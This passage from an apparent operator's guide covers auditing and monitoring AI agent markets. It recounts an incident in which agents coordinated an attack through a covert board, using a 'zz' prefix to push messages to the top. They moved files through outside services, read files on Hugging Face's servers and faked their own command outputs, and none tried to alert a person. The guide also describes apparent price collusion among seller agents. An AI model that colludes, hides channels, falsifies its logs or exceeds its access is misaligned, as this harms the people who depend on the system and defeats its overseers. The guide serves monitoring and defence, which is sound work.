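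They also tried a third format, a table, and had agents play against four simple programs, such as one that always cooperates. The last column below compares the effect of switching from prose to a list in the two settings.

| Model | Largest change in cooperation between formats | Effect of switching to a list, with a copy compared with simple programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75 points | 48 points larger |
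| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78 points | 46 points larger |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36 points | 29 points larger |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 points | 9 points smaller |

Testing one agent against scripted partners would therefore have understated the problem for three models and overstated it for the fourth, so the operator can't stop after step 2.

Format also mattered in a simulated social network of 100 agents. When the descriptions were in prose instead of a list, GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action, such as posting or replying, 99.7% of the time, but chose the same agent to reply to or repost only 55% of the time. An operator who counted only posts and replies would have missed the change.

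Sarangi and colleagues found a similar effect in a study of writing style. Rewording the prompt that asks agents to act had a larger effect on how much posts varied between agents than switching from GPT-4o-mini to the stronger GPT-4o.

The audits can be unstable too. An earlier version of the paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), reported that GPT-5.2 agents split further into camps when they saw ten recommended posts instead of five, and that how often they were active made no clear difference. The later version reports the reverse for the same model. An operator should therefore repeat an audit before relying on its list of harmless details.

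Both versions recommend registering the changes in advance, along with the criteria for deciding whether the claim still holds after them. The result then falls into one of four classes. In the social network experiment, which helps illustrate these classes, the claim was that agents interact mostly with others on their own side.

- Robust: the claim survives. Depending on which side held the hubs, between 69% and 76% of interactions stayed within a side, but it was always a majority.
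- Scope-limited: the claim holds only under some realistic conditions. When the starting network had fewer links within each side, the share fell to 46%.
- Implementation-sensitive: the claim depends on a detail that should not matter, as cooperation depended on the format of the instructions.
- Inconclusive: the evidence can't settle it.

Some owners on the market will write their agents' instructions in paragraphs and others in lists, so the operator should include both formats in every test population, in roughly the proportions that owners use. In a simulation of people, the format of an instruction is a nuisance because it doesn't correspond to any difference between people, but on the market it is a real difference between agents.

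### What results from older models are worth

Much of the research on agent networks, including the experiments on reposting, observation links and naming games, used small or older models. If a change of format can move one model by 78 points and another by 8, an operator can't apply a critical mass or a sharing rate from these studies to current agents.

Newer models are not necessarily safer. More capable models herded less in the music market, but on the sepsis task, the most capable model lost the most from working in a team.

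Older results are still useful for choosing what to test. They identify hubs, visible counts and shared inputs as likely sources of trouble, and the operator can repeat their methods with its own agents. The operator should run the test again whenever a new model takes over a large share of the market.

### Four signs to watch

Owners will bring models and instructions that no trial included, so the operator also has to watch the market once it opens. The trial runs that passed show what is normal for each sign below.

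| Sign | What to count | Possible false alarms | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| New channels | Agents writing in an unusual place, and others reading it soon afterwards | A new feature, or shops sharing fault codes | Save a copy, read a sample, then restrict who can write there |
| Concentration | Share of messages and assigned tasks that come from the ten busiest agents | A large wholesaler, or a battery recall | Ask the owners for an explanation and limit how many new agents each can contact per day |
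| Faster joining | Time between an agent's first contact with a behaviour and its first copy of it | An urgent notice that agents should act on | Delay reposts and hold the affected payments |
| Prices moving together | Gap between price and cost for rival sellers | A supplier's price rise, or a holiday rush | Limit quote requests from accounts that rarely buy |

If the operator checks all four signs every hour, it makes 96 checks a day. With a false alarm rate of 1% per check, it will get about one false alarm a day, which a safety lead can handle. Stricter limits would produce fewer false alarms but take longer to detect real trouble.

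### New channels and busy agents

Heavy traffic may reveal a channel before anyone reads its contents. Wijk and colleagues report that on 4 July 2026, agents used OpenAI's software store so heavily that it went down, which led to a security investigation the next day. The agents that started a new board a few days later began their messages with "zz", which put the messages at the top of the list other agents saw. About 1.2 million of the 20 million entries in that part of the store began this way. Counting how entries begin could have revealed this pattern, which a filter for forbidden words would have missed.

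An operator that finds a channel between agents has reason to read it, but not to punish every agent that used it. OpenAI concludes in its technical report on the incident that communication between agents is not a problem in itself. If the operator closes a channel, it should expect agents to look for another. During the attack, some agents also passed files through outside services and through datasets on Hugging Face itself.

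The operator should count the ten busiest agents together because leadership can pass from one agent to another. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the board's main coordinator sent about 20% of all assignments on 9 July but only 5% by 11 July, when other agents were directing much of the attack. An operator who tracked only the first coordinator could have concluded that the danger was fading.

It is unclear how much removing coordinators would help. Early on 12 July, the most important coordinators stopped, and activity on the board fell sharply. But many ordinary agents stopped at the same time, so the fall doesn't show what removing only the coordinators would have done.

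### Joining times and prices

Joining times matter because a group can change its behaviour within hours. At about 04:40 on 11 July, an agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. The share of the board's agents that took part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90% in less than a day. A daily report would have come too late to stop most of them.

Suppose sellers on the market normally take a week to copy a new way of describing batteries, and the typical time falls to three hours. The operator can compare sellers that have seen the new description with similar sellers that have not. If both groups change their descriptions at the same time, the cause is more likely to be a shared model or a notice they all received, and delaying reposts would do little. If only the first group changes, the description is probably spreading from seller to seller.

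The operator should track the gap between price and cost instead of looking only for price rises. Suppose the cost of a laptop falls from $200 to $170. Competing sellers would lower their prices, but the five laptop sellers stay at $290, so each now makes $120 per laptop instead of $90. A check for sudden price rises would miss this because no price has risen. If costs had instead risen by $30 and all five had charged $30 more, their prices would have moved together for an innocent reason.

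Sellers may be posing as buyers to watch each other's private quotes. To test this, the operator can limit quote requests from accounts that rarely buy, for a randomly chosen half of the laptop models. If the gap between price and cost shrinks only in that half, the sellers were probably relying on those quotes. If the gap stays the same in both halves, the operator needs another explanation before it fines anyone.

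### Checking the records and the monitor

All four signs depend on accurate records, which agents may tamper with. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which agents had faked the output of some of their own commands. The cases they found were small tests, but the researchers could not rule out better-hidden cases. The market's operator should therefore count messages and payments on its own servers, where agents can't edit the results, and compare a random sample with the agents' logs.

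Operators can't rely on agents to report one another. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which it tried to.

Using AI models to read the logs can be unreliable and expensive. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, which often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it read. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The work took roughly $400,000 in computing credits, or about $300 per transcript. The market's logs would be much shorter, but it still makes sense to start with simple counts and read closely only where they look unusual. A monitor that runs on a different model from the agents may also share fewer of their mistakes.

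OpenAI states that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe, but it made that judgement already knowing what to look for. The market's operator can test its monitor more directly by using its own accounts to plant harmless imitations of each sign, without telling the staff who watch the alarms. If the staff catch 40 of 50 imitations, the monitor's true detection rate for such cases is probably between about 70% and 90%. Real offenders may hide better than the imitations, so the operator should update the planted cases whenever it discovers a new trick.
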